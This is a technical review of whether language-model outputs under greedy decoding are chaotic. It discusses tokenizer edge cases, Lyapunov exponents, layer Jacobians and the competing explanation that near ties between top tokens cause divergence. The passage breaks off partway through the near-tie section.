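# Chaotic sensitivity of language model outputs to small prompt changes under greedy decoding

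## Greedy decoding, prompt edits and the meaning of chaos

A language model continues text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one. Greedy decoding, the simplest such rule, always takes the highest-scoring token. In principle, the same prompt therefore always produces the same continuation, but a slight change to the prompt can change almost all of the output. Some researchers describe this sensitivity using terms from chaos theory, which is best known from weather prediction. Others explain the same divergences without it.

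In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with an opening quotation mark and the words "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Greedy decoding, which involves no chance, completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king." When they added a single space to the end of the prompt, the continuation began "ills of the world are seen". The extra space lowered the model's probability for "one" from 0.98 to 5 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about two million.

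### One generation step

Each step starts by converting the text to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with an integer. GPT-2's tokenizer turns the proverb prompt into nine integers, the last of which stands for "the" together with the space before it. Each integer selects a row from a large table, and that row, a list of numbers called an embedding, enters the network. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each.

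The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, 28 in that model. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each position on its own. Normalization steps in between keep the numbers from growing without limit. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so an edit near the start of a prompt must go through attention to affect the next token.

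At the top of the stack, the network multiplies the last position's hidden state by another large matrix and obtains one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further formula converts logits to probabilities, but it keeps their order, so greedy decoding can ignore it. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, write the step as

z_t = f(x, y_<t),  y_t = argmax_v z_t(v)

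Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the sequence of tokens generated so far, z_t is the list of logits at step t, and the argmax returns the token v with the largest logit. The program appends this token, y_t, to the context and repeats the process.

A text classifier outputs one label and stops, but in generation each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later step. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) shows the effect of this difference by changing the model's arithmetic very slightly while keeping the text the same. The change never flipped a clear-cut classification label. In greedy generation, it changed a token within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts selected for the test, and by the end 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. We can't estimate a rate from three selected prompts, but they show how much of the divergence comes from feeding tokens back into the input.

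Greedy decoding also cannot go back and change a token it has chosen. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-2 Small was asked which famous city is the capital of Spain. The greedy answer was "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain." After "The city of", Barcelona was only 1.15 times as probable as Madrid. The rest of the sentence fits Madrid far better, but Barcelona was already part of the context when the model generated it.

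With exact arithmetic, greedy decoding produces the same output every time it runs on the same prompt. The weights do not change after training, so the same string gives the same token IDs, embeddings, hidden states, logits and top token. If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule, such as taking the one with the lower ID, decides between them. The next step then starts from an identical context, and the same reasoning applies. Real hardware is slightly less consistent, because rounding can depend on how many requests a machine handles at once. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a prompt whose greedy output first differed at token 58 when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone.

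### What counts as a small edit

Text is discrete, so a prompt cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, whereas a physicist can move a starting point by a millionth of a unit. The usual measure of how far apart two texts are is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, so two different prompts are always at least one edit apart.

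The answer also depends on whether one counts characters or tokens. In another example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into four tokens, the last two of which are " wor" and "l". Adding the missing "d" reduces the count to three, because " world" is a single token. The two strings are therefore one edit apart in characters and two apart in tokens. Even the token distance understates the difference for the model, whose most likely next token after the incomplete string produces "Hello, worlwide".

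The same mechanism explains the proverb. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, point out that tokenizer training conventionally splits text just before each space, so the tokens it learns can begin with a space but not end with one. The GPT-2 token that had probability 0.98 was " one", including the space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model would have to finish the proverb with "one" directly after a separate space token, a sequence that ordinary training text hardly ever contains. Xu and colleagues call this the partial token problem. In their starkest example, a small Llama model is given the prompt "natural language processin", and the letter "g" has a probability of 0.002.

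The problem also occurs without stray spaces. In Chinese, which does not put spaces between words, Xu and colleagues found that 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In program code, most tokenizers put more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks inside a token. They also gave models the trivial task of repeating a sentence whose opening was already in the prompt. When that opening stopped partway through a token, leading models gave the right continuation about a thousandth of the probability they gave it when the opening stopped at a token boundary, and larger models did no better. The proverb is therefore real evidence of sensitivity, specifically to an edit that looks negligible on the page but greatly changes the model's actual input. The two continuations differed from the first token, without any gradual build-up.

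Other edits leave most of the token sequence unchanged. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested adding a space at the start or end of the prompt, a greeting, or a closing "Thank you", and counted how many predictions each edit changed across eleven tasks. A trailing space changed 13 predictions on CoPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, and 176 on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. Adding "Thank you" changed 22 and 165, respectively. By comparison, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) changed 874 and 978. These counts exclude changes in wording that left the answer the same.

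Some studies instead fix the amount of change. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) alters characters, shuffles the text or substitutes tokens at fixed rates such as 5 or 30 percent, though a 30 percent edit is no longer small. It compares random substitutions with those chosen by HotFlip, a method that looks for the most damaging swap. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) orders its edits by kind. Each of its twenty scenes has a base prompt and four variants, in this order: one changed content word, a paraphrase, a newswire rewrite and a translation. A translation replaces nearly every character but keeps the meaning, while inserting "not" changes few characters but can reverse the meaning. No single number captures both kinds of change, and results from studies that measure edits differently are hard to compare.

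Jaca and colleagues add a small random vector to the prompt's embeddings. They say they perturb embeddings rather than text to control the size of the change, and they fix the vector's length between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in their experiments. A much shorter vector would be lost in the computation's rounding noise, and a much longer one would change the first generated token. However, a perturbed embedding matches no row of the embedding table, so no user could type the corresponding prompt.

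### Sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

The idea that those nudges test comes from meteorology. In 1961 Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a computer weather simulation whose equations contained no randomness. He restarted it from the middle by typing in a value from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506, although the machine had been using 0.506127. The new run matched the old one at first, then differed in the last decimal places. The differences doubled about every four days of simulated weather until, somewhere in the second month, the two runs had nothing in common. That timing is consistent with the initial gap of 0.000127, which needs 13 doublings, or 52 days, to reach one.

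A dynamical system is a rule that takes each state to the next, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). It shows sensitive dependence if arbitrarily close starting states end up far apart. The definition requires that, however small a distance we choose, some starting states within that distance of each other later separate.

Chaos requires more than the separation of nearby paths. Under the rule x' = 2x, the gap between two different positive starting values doubles at every step, but both values grow towards infinity in a way that is easy to predict. In a chaotic system, the states must also stay within a limited region (boundedness), so paths that keep separating must also keep folding back, and the motion must not settle into a repeating cycle. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) applies a practical version of these criteria to a loop built from a language model, labelling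 an orbit chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent is positive and a search finds no period.

The Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. If the gap at the start is δ₀, then after t steps, for as long as it remains small, it is roughly

δ_t ≈ δ₀ · e^(λt)

Nearby paths move apart when λ is positive and converge when it is negative. Finch (2007), in *Lyapunov Exponents*, shows how to calculate λ when the state is a single number. Each step multiplies a tiny gap by the absolute value of the slope of f at the current point, so many steps multiply it by the product of these values along the path. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and λ is the long-run average of ln|f'(x)|. When the state is a long vector, as in a neural network, the Jacobian replaces the slope. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates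 a tiny change in a function's input to the change in its output. The largest exponent corresponds to the direction in which gaps grow fastest.

The standard worked example is the logistic map, x' = 4x(1 − x). A value between 0 and 1 stays between 0 and 1, so the map is bounded. Its slope is 4 − 8x. Near either end of the range a step therefore stretches a gap almost fourfold, and near the middle it shrinks the gap almost to nothing. On average stretching wins. The exponent is exactly ln 2, about 0.693, a value that numericjungle's *dynamical systems lab 6 lyapunov* (2026) also confirms numerically. The exact solution in MathWorld's *Logistic Map--r=4* makes it easy to see why:

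x_n = ½ [1 − cos(2ⁿ · arccos(1 − 2x₀))]

Each step doubles an angle, which doubles any error in that angle, and the cosine folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1.

So a gap of one millionth doubles, on average, with each step. After 20 steps it has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and is of order one. Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 go as follows.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
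|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

On a plot, the two runs would look like one line for the first ten steps. Knowing the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps. After step 20, the gap can't grow any further and fluctuates irregularly. The sign of the exponent depends on the constant in the formula. With 3.83 in place of 4, the map settles into a cycle of three values and the exponent is negative.

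Applying these ideas to a language model requires choosing a state and a unit of time. Jaca and colleagues use the hidden states in the context window as the state and one generated token as the time step. They also follow a single token up through the layers. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (March 2025) had already used a layer-by-layer approach. It defines "quasi-Lyapunov exponents" between two layers, which are positive when a small difference at the lower layer has grown by the time it reaches the upper one. The "quasi" seems appropriate because a few dozen layers are too few for a long-run average.

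### Margins, token flips and the first divergence

Text generation also has a complication that the logistic map lacks. At each step, the model reduces thousands of scores to a single token, so two runs can differ in every hidden state and still produce the same text.

Jaca and colleagues call a difference of this kind latent. A token flip is a step at which the perturbed run picks a different token from the original run, and the latent phase is the stretch before the first flip. They found that gaps between runs mostly open in jumps at these flips, so a smooth exponential curve fits them poorly. They therefore also report the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated until two runs first pick different tokens. A short time means high sensitivity. In the proverb example, the runs differed from the first token, so there was no latent phase.

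How easily a token flips depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit at that step. A gap of m between two logits makes the higher token e^m times as probable as the lower. Barcelona was 1.15 times as probable as Madrid, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.14, so the margin at that step was no larger than that. Most steps have much larger margins. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured a median margin of 3.0 over 30,000 generated positions, which makes the top token about 20 times as probable as the second.

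That study compared ordinary greedy output with speculative decoding, a speed-up in which the model checks several drafted tokens in one pass. The two methods should produce identical output, but slight differences in rounding can make them diverge. The median divergence came at token 38. At the points of divergence, the margin had a median of zero and never exceeded 0.023, while only 1.1 percent of all positions had margins that small. Du and colleagues saw the same contrast when they ran the small model TinyLlama on school mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats. The median margin was around 10⁻⁵ at steps where the outputs diverged and 5.9 at matched steps where they agreed. A step is a near tie when its margin is so small that a slight change can reorder the top tokens.

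Both sets of figures come from rounding differences, with the prompt held fixed. A reworded prompt may shift the logits by far more, enough to change the chosen token even where the margin is large enough to withstand rounding. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the sequences that diverged from the original later shared a run of eight tokens with it.

Researchers interpret this behaviour in three ways. Jaca and colleagues argue that generation is chaotic, meaning that the network amplifies small latent differences until they change a token. Du and colleagues argue that the deciding factor is near ties between the top candidate tokens. Small differences are present in every run but have no visible effect until a step with a near tie, after which feedback spreads the change. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* represents the view that most small differences fade or stay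 bounded, because the influence of a difference between two prompts decays as more text follows them.

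## The view that greedy generation is chaotic

Jaca and colleagues make the fullest case for chaos. They argue that attention and the feed-forward blocks amplify small differences while normalization keeps the hidden states bounded, so the network acts on a long list of numbers roughly as the logistic map acts on one number. They first compare pairs of runs that start almost identically, then look for the parts of the network that make the runs diverge.

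### Two runs from almost the same start

Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the prompts also call for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel or an explanation of how childhood experiences shape personality. For each prompt, they create a set of nearby starting points by adding random nudges, all of the same length r, to the embedding. They apply each nudge only once, before the first token.

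It is less obvious how to measure the gap between two runs, because there is no standard distance between long texts or between vectors of 1,536 numbers. The main measure is cosine distance,

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 0 when two hidden states point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It compares token 50 of one run with token 50 of the other. If one run merely inserts an extra word early on, every later pair is out of step, and the distance is large even if the two texts mean much the same.

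Jaca and colleagues therefore add measures that treat each run as a curve. Dynamic time warping speeds up or slows down parts of one run to match the other, then adds up the remaining gaps. The Fréchet distance is the largest gap left under the best such matching. The Hausdorff distance ignores order and is the largest distance from any point on either curve to the nearest point on the other. They also convert each generated sentence into a vector with a separate sentence-encoding model and compare the vectors, which brings the measurement closer to meaning.

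### The latent phase and the jump

During the latent phase, both runs choose the same tokens and differ only in their hidden states. This gap may even shrink, which makes the Lyapunov exponent estimated over this phase negative. Then, at one step, the two runs rank different tokens first. Each run appends its own choice to its context, so the inputs to the next step differ by a whole token instead of a tiny vector. The measured gap jumps, more tokens differ, and the runs move apart quickly until the distance levels off, because the distance between normalized hidden states is bounded. About 90 percent of pairs followed this pattern, though the step at which the gap jumped varied widely between nudges.

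Other experiments, including the change of arithmetic in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, have produced the same pattern. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) nudged a hidden state at a single step while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played all five members of a committee debating health policy. They selected 15 runs in which the nudge had changed a token, then let the debate continue. The text stayed different in all 15, although the preference or decision changed in only four. They make no claim about chaos, but their result supports the second half of the pattern, in which one changed token is enough to make the text of two runs stay different.

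The first half is harder to interpret. Jaca and colleagues write that the perturbation accumulates, amplified by attention, until it is large enough to change a token. Yet the distance they measure can shrink over this same stretch. A possible answer is that they measure only the newest token's hidden state, which is just part of the system's state. A difference could grow in the stored results for earlier tokens, which attention reads at every step, without showing up there, but they do not measure such growth directly. The competing explanation is that the difference stays small and changes a token only when the top two candidates nearly tie.

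*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that if noise in the logits never changes which token ranks first, the written reasoning is identical to the reasoning without noise. At each step, the same history gives the same token, so the next step also starts from the same history. The proof adds fresh noise at each step, so noise that doesn't change the chosen token has no effect on later steps. In the experiments by Jaca and colleagues, however, the perturbed prompt stays in the context, and every later token can attend to it.

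Even so, this persistence works differently from the growth in Lorenz's weather model or the logistic map. Each step of the logistic map multiplies the gap between two runs again, so after 20 steps the gap has been multiplied 20 times in succession. In a language model, as long as two runs print the same tokens, a difference in the prompt reaches the newest logits through the same 28 layers, whether the model has generated five tokens or five hundred. Each new token starts from an identical embedding and picks up the difference only by attending to earlier positions. Generating more tokens adds routes from the prompt to the output, but none that passes through more layers, so there is no obvious reason to expect the difference to grow exponentially from token to token before the first flip.

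The poor exponential fits mentioned earlier are consistent with this. Jaca and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens rule out a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. They use the first-divergence time instead, which is a sensible measure of sensitivity but can't replace the exponent in an argument for chaos. Two runs can diverge equally early because a gap grew fast or because the top two tokens were nearly tied at an early step, and the first-divergence time doesn't distinguish these cases.

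Sentence vectors give smoother curves, in which the distance rises more gradually before leveling off. Jaca and colleagues attribute the smoothness to averaging, since a sentence vector combines many tokens. The sliding window they apply to hidden states, usually 16 tokens wide, has a similar effect because it spreads a sudden jump over 16 steps. A smooth rise in these curves is therefore weak evidence that the underlying difference grows smoothly. Jaca and colleagues also suggest that outputs cluster by meaning, and that two runs stay in one cluster for a while, then separate when one crosses into another. This would fit the long periods of little change and the sudden jumps, but so would rare near-ties between tokens.

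### Stretching and folding inside a layer

To find which parts of the network stretch differences and which fold them back, Jaca and colleagues calculate the Jacobian of each component of a layer and summarize it in two numbers. The spectral norm is the stretch in the single most sensitive direction. The other number is the average squared stretch over all directions,

λ̄ = ‖J‖_F² / D

where ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in the Jacobian and D is the length of the hidden state. The two can differ greatly. A component that doubled a difference in one of 1,536 directions and halved it in all the others would have a spectral norm of 2 but an average squared stretch of only about 0.25, and it would shrink a random nudge to about half its length.

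The feed-forward block multiplies a token's hidden state by two large matrices, passes one of the results through a curved function, uses it to scale the other result, and then compresses the product back to the original length. Its spectral norm is above 1 in every layer. The average squared stretch is also above 1 except in the first few layers, and both rise towards the end of the network. Most directions need not expand for this to hold, but a randomly chosen nudge does grow on average. Jaca and colleagues also derive an approximation,

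λ̄ ≈ F_down (F_gate · d² + F_up · s²)

in which the three F terms measure the sizes of the weight matrices, s² is the average squared strength of the gate, and d² is a similar average for the gate's sensitivity to its input. The approximation follows the measured values closely, with its largest errors in the second and third layers. The expansion therefore follows from the overall size of the trained weights and activations, and does not depend on some delicate arrangement of them.

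Attention is more complicated, because a nudge affects it in two ways. An attention head computes Y = AXW, where X contains the hidden states, A contains the attention weights, and W combines two trained matrices. If X changes slightly, the output changes by

δY = (δA)XW + A(δX)W

In the second term, the attention weights stay fixed and average the differences across tokens. An average can't be larger than the largest difference that went into it, so any stretching in this term has to come from W. The first term covers changes in the attention weights. If attention is split evenly between two tokens, raising one token's attention score by 0.01 shifts about 0.0025 of the weight to it. If that token already had 99 percent of the weight, the same change would shift only about 0.0001. Attention is therefore most sensitive when its weight is spread out. The heads in this model do spread their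 weight, with entropy, a measure of that spread, between 40 and 80 percent of the maximum. For whole sequences, the spectral norm of attention is above 1 in every layer and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

Normalization provides the folding. It divides each hidden state x by its root-mean-square size S, and its Jacobian is

J = (1/S)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The part in brackets removes any difference that lies along x, because such a difference only changes the vector's length, and rescaling undoes that. The factor 1/S shrinks what remains if S is greater than 1. If an earlier block has made the hidden state ten times longer, the next normalization makes the difference ten times smaller before it enters another block. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) proves a related upper limit on stretching for attention layers applied in a loop. The limit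 falls as the vectors entering normalization get longer.

The same formula implies that normalization enlarges a difference where S is below 1. Hidden states tend to be shortest near the input. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* reports that their length in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model grows by about 32 percent per layer up to layer 9 and by about 8 percent per layer after that. The short vectors in the early layers may help explain why differences grow fastest there.

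Finally, each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This residual connection lets a difference bypass the block unchanged, including the part that normalization removed on the way in. A difference δ entering a block with Jacobian J leaves with squared length

‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δᵀJδ

so it shrinks only if the last term is negative enough to outweigh the second. In other words, the block has to push against the difference for the difference to get smaller.

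To see how the parts work together, Jaca and colleagues nudge the hidden state of one token and follow the difference up through the network. It grows rapidly in the first few layers, stays roughly level through the middle and contracts in the last layers. They interpret the contraction as the model narrowing the set of next tokens. In the middle layers, the size of the difference is proportional to the size of the nudge, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 is exact proportionality. They find the same behaviour in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Proportionality shows that the Jacobians describe the response well, but it isn't a sign of chaos, because any smooth function responds in proportion to a small enough nudge.

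The measurements show that some parts of the network stretch and others fold, so whether a difference grows overall depends on how the parts line up. If one layer stretches a direction that the next layer shrinks, multiplying their spectral norms greatly overstates the growth. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the full Jacobian of every layer in three larger models. They found that the directions a layer stretches most align little better than chance with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. When they multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, only about seven of 4,096 directions carried a difference from the first layer to the last. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo, another model in the study, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it.

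*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* describes an extreme case in a soft-token loop, which feeds a model the probability-weighted average of its next-token embeddings instead of one chosen token. In this case, the loop has a cycle of eight steps. Each step stretches some direction, but all directions shrink over the full cycle, so the cycle is stable. A spectral norm above 1 in every layer can therefore occur with or without chaos.

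The studies also disagree on where in the network differences grow. Jaca and colleagues compare their result to the Jacobians of the larger models, which do show a similar narrowing to a few directions. However, Fernando and Guitchounts describe middle layers that contract and late layers that expand again, whereas in the 1.5-billion-parameter model the difference stays level in the middle layers and contracts in the late ones. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai compared reworded versions of the same prompt and found that the average distance between their hidden states rose from 0.17 at the bottom of the network to 6.70 at layer 27. These are raw distances, so some of the rise may only reflect longer vectors.

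Hidden states can also recover from a disturbance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector was added to a model's hidden states, they turned back towards their original direction over the following layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar return for hidden states moved to an artificial position, most reliably from the middle layers. Both studies used deliberate displacements, which may behave differently from tiny random ones, but they show that amplification is not the general rule within a single pass.

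### The quasi-Lyapunov exponent

A year before these experiments, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* had already argued from its quasi-Lyapunov exponent that language models are chaotic systems. For a disturbance δ_m introduced at layer m, which causes a difference δ_{m,n} at layer n, the exponent is

λ_{m,n} = lim_{|δ_m|→0} [1/(n − m)] · ln(|δ_{m,n}| / |δ_m|)

If a difference triples over ten layers, the exponent is ln 3 divided by 10, or about 0.11 per layer. According to the paper, this differs from the ordinary exponent because the number of layers is limited and each layer applies a different function, whereas a dynamical system normally repeats the same one.

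The measurement is much narrower than the definition. It uses the 40-layer, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and shows results for the sentence "Cats are animals". The experimenters changed a single number in one token's hidden state by 0.01, or in another version by 1 percent of its value, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. They then marked each position in the next layer's output as divergent if its number changed by more than the original disturbance, and as convergent otherwise. The earlier layers were mostly convergent and the deeper ones strongly divergent, which appears to be the reverse of the early growth and late contraction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

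The conflict may come partly from measuring each number separately. If a disturbance to one number changed each of the 5,120 numbers in the next layer by a tenth of that amount, every position would count as convergent, but the total length of the difference would grow about sevenfold. Growth in the hidden states creates the opposite problem in deeper layers. If a vector lengthens by 8 percent per layer and a difference keeps its share of that length, the exponent is about 0.08 even though the two states are no further apart in relative terms.

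A second experiment measured sensitivity by the model's accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. In every layer, the experimenters set the numbers with the smallest absolute values to zero. Removing the smallest 5 percent reduced accuracy by more than 20 percent. This result doesn't establish sensitive dependence, which concerns the effect of one small difference at the start. The experimenters repeated the intervention in all 40 layers of every pass, and a system without chaos could also fail under such repeated damage.

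The paper defines another quasi-Lyapunov exponent that would suit greedy decoding better, with generated tokens as the unit of time, but reports no measurements of it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* finds positive Lyapunov exponents in its soft-token loops, but it treats ordinary generation as a different system and describes the results of both earlier studies as "chaoslike sensitivity".

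### Limiting how far back attention can reach

Jaca and colleagues ran the most direct test of what carries a difference forward. They restricted attention to a sliding window of w tokens, so that each token could attend only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, and measured the first-divergence time for different values of w.

With w = 1, no token receives information from earlier positions, and the runs never diverge. With very small windows, they diverge almost at once, because the first generated tokens depend heavily on the last few nudged tokens of the prompt. With intermediate windows, the runs are stable again because the larger context weakens the nudge's influence on the first generated tokens. Both runs therefore generate the same tokens, which gradually fill the window until the prompt can no longer affect generation. With large windows, the prompt continues to affect generation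 and the runs diverge again, but later than with very small windows.

The result therefore switches from stable to unstable, back to stable, and then to unstable again as the window widens. Feed-forward blocks and normalization process each token separately, so the window's width can affect them only through the output of attention. Those parts alone would not produce this pattern. Jaca and colleagues conclude that the perturbation grows through attention.

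The experiment shows that attention carries the difference, though the result for w = 1 was certain in advance. It leaves open whether attention also does most of the amplifying, because the feed-forward blocks amplify differences too and were left in place. The smallest windows are also far from the model's normal operating conditions. A model that can attend to only a few tokens may well produce poor text, with many near-ties between candidate next tokens, which would make early divergence likely for reasons unrelated to normal generation.

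The intermediate windows are the most informative, and they don't fully support the chaotic view. After the prompt has left the window, it can still influence the output through the stored results of tokens that attended to it. Each of the 28 layers can pass information forward by at most w − 1 positions, so after 28 × (w − 1) identical tokens no effect of the prompt change can remain, and the two runs are exactly the same from then on. In the logistic map a difference keeps growing on its own, whereas here it disappears unless the prompt stays in the window or the runs choose different tokens first.

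### Recurrence and dimension

Jaca and colleagues also look for geometric signs of chaos within single runs, using recurrence plots. A recurrence plot is a square grid with one row and one column for each token, and a dot wherever the hidden states at two steps are close together. If a run repeats itself exactly, the dots form long diagonal lines. In a chaotic system such as Lorenz's, the diagonals are short, because the system comes near an earlier state, follows the old path for a while and then leaves it. Plots from the first layer look like noise, while those from the last layer contain many short diagonals, along with blocks where the text stays on one subject.

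Their second tool is the correlation dimension. They measure how fast the fraction of point pairs within a distance ε of each other grows with ε. This fraction is proportional to ε for points along a line and to ε² for points across a surface. Trajectories in the last layer behave like points on an object with far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. This regularity broke down when the model sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.6 instead.

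Both findings fit a chaotic system, but ordinary features of language could also produce them. Texts return to earlier phrases and subjects and then move on, which would also give short diagonals. Jaca and colleagues found that lists and repeated templates produce stripes in the plots, so the wording clearly affects them. The dimension was compared with that of random vectors, which is a weak test. They report that even the embedding table, a fixed list of about 150,000 vectors with no motion, has a much lower dimension than random vectors. A stronger test would pass a human-written text through the same layers and check whether its plots and dimensions differ.

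They conclude more cautiously, suggesting that language models operate "near the edge of chaos", the border between stable and chaotic behavior. For this idea they cite Tomihari and Karakida, who found that their best-performing looped models had a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero. At zero, small differences on average neither grow nor shrink exponentially. The exponent has a clear meaning in those models because they apply the same attention layer repeatedly, but the result does not transfer directly to a model that has a stack of different layers and chooses a token after each pass.

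### One small model and a very small nudge

All the paired runs come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 90 percent figure applies only to that model under these nudges. The replication on Phi-4-mini-instruct covered the Jacobians and the growth of differences across layers, and a related window experiment on a second model gave a similar curve. Jaca and colleagues expect the pattern to hold more widely, but they call for tests across model sizes and training methods.

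The choice of perturbation also affects the result. The upper limit on r keeps the first generated token unchanged, which is reasonable for studying slow divergence but guarantees some latent phase. A prompt edit doesn't guarantee one, because it replaces whole embeddings and may shift the position of everything after it. In the GPT-2 proverb example, a single space changed the first generated token.

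Jaca and colleagues require the nudge size r to exceed the noise floor of FP16, the 16-bit number format they use. They put this floor at about 5 × 10⁻⁴, the spacing between neighbouring FP16 numbers in the range from 0.5 to 1, where most activations lie. But their main experiments use 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ or 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the attention-window experiment uses 10⁻⁴, all below that floor.

This comparison understates the difficulty, because r is the length of the entire nudge while the floor applies to each stored number. A nudge of length 4 × 10⁻⁴, spread evenly over the 1,536 numbers of one token's embedding, changes each number by about 10⁻⁵, and by less if it covers several tokens. FP16 can register such a change only in small numbers, because its spacing narrows towards zero. The spacing is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ near 0.01, but near 0.5 a change of 10⁻⁵ would usually be lost to rounding. Jaca and colleagues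 reply that the response is still proportional to r at the values they chose, which suggests that the nudge survives rounding on average. It is unclear how much of each divergence the nudge causes directly and how much comes from the rounding it disturbs.

The distinction matters because rounding introduces its own sensitivity. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues found in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) that disturbances near the rounding limit can either die out or grow rapidly in the early layers. If rounding separates the runs, the experiments reveal more about the model as run in 16-bit arithmetic than about the function its weights define. Repeating them in 32-bit arithmetic with the same nudges would help to distinguish the effect of rounding from that of the nudges. If the nudges drive the divergence, the first-divergence times should stay roughly the same.

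## The view that near ties between tokens explain the divergence

In the second account, a small difference between the runs doesn't change the output until it exceeds the margin between the top two tokens at some step. The runs then choose different tokens, and the text that follows diverges. This would produce the long quiet phase and sudden jump that Jaca and colleagues observed, even if the difference had not grown from one token to the next before the jump.

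### The exact condition for a flip

Du and colleagues state precisely when the top token changes. Take the logits z of the original run at some step and the logits ẑ of the perturbed run at the same step, and write Δz(v) = ẑ(v) − z(v) for the change in token v's logit. Let a be the original top token. Another token v overtakes it if ẑ(v) > ẑ(a), which is the same as z(v) + Δz(v) > z(a) + Δz(a). Rearranging gives

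Δz(v) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(v)

The right side is a's original lead over v, and the left side is how much v has gained on a. Leaving exact ties aside, the top token changes if and only if at least one rival meets this condition. The result is simple algebra, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, so it holds whether the logits change because of rounding, a small change to the embeddings or a reworded prompt.

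Suppose token A has a logit of 10.00, token B has a logit of 9.97, and all other tokens have much lower logits. The margin of 0.03 makes A only 1.03 times as probable as B.

| Change to the logits | A | B | B's gain on A | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 9.97 | 0 | A |
| Both rise by 5 | 15.00 | 14.97 | 0 | A |
| A falls by 0.01, B rises by 0.01 | 9.99 | 9.98 | 0.02 | A |
| A falls by 0.02, B rises by 0.02 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.04 | B |
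| A rises by 0.02, B falls by 0.02 | 10.02 | 9.95 | −0.04 | A |

Shifting both logits by 5 does not change the choice, while opposite shifts of 0.02 do. The overall size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the text. But if no logit moves by more than ε, no token can gain more than 2ε on another, so a margin above 2ε guarantees the same choice.

### Margins compared with accumulated error

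The condition doesn't explain why some runs diverge and others don't. Diverging runs might build up unusually large errors, or they might reach a step with an unusually small margin. Du and colleagues tested this with their TinyLlama runs on 100 problems in FP16 and in bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits but covers a wider range of values. The two outputs differed on 59 problems and agreed on the other 41. For each group, they compared the two runs' hidden states, logits and margins at a chosen step, which was the point of divergence if the outputs differed.

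| Measured at the chosen step | 59 diverging problems | 41 agreeing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between last-layer hidden states | 1.022 | 1.135 |
| Distance between logits | 4.928 | 5.559 |
| Margin | 0.039 | 5.733 |

The diverging runs had slightly smaller errors than the agreeing ones, but their margins were about 150 times smaller. Spread over TinyLlama's 32,000 tokens, the error changes a typical logit by about 0.026 and the gap between two logits by about 0.037. A change of that size could reverse the diverging runs' margin of 0.039, but it is far too small to reverse the agreeing runs' margin of 5.7.

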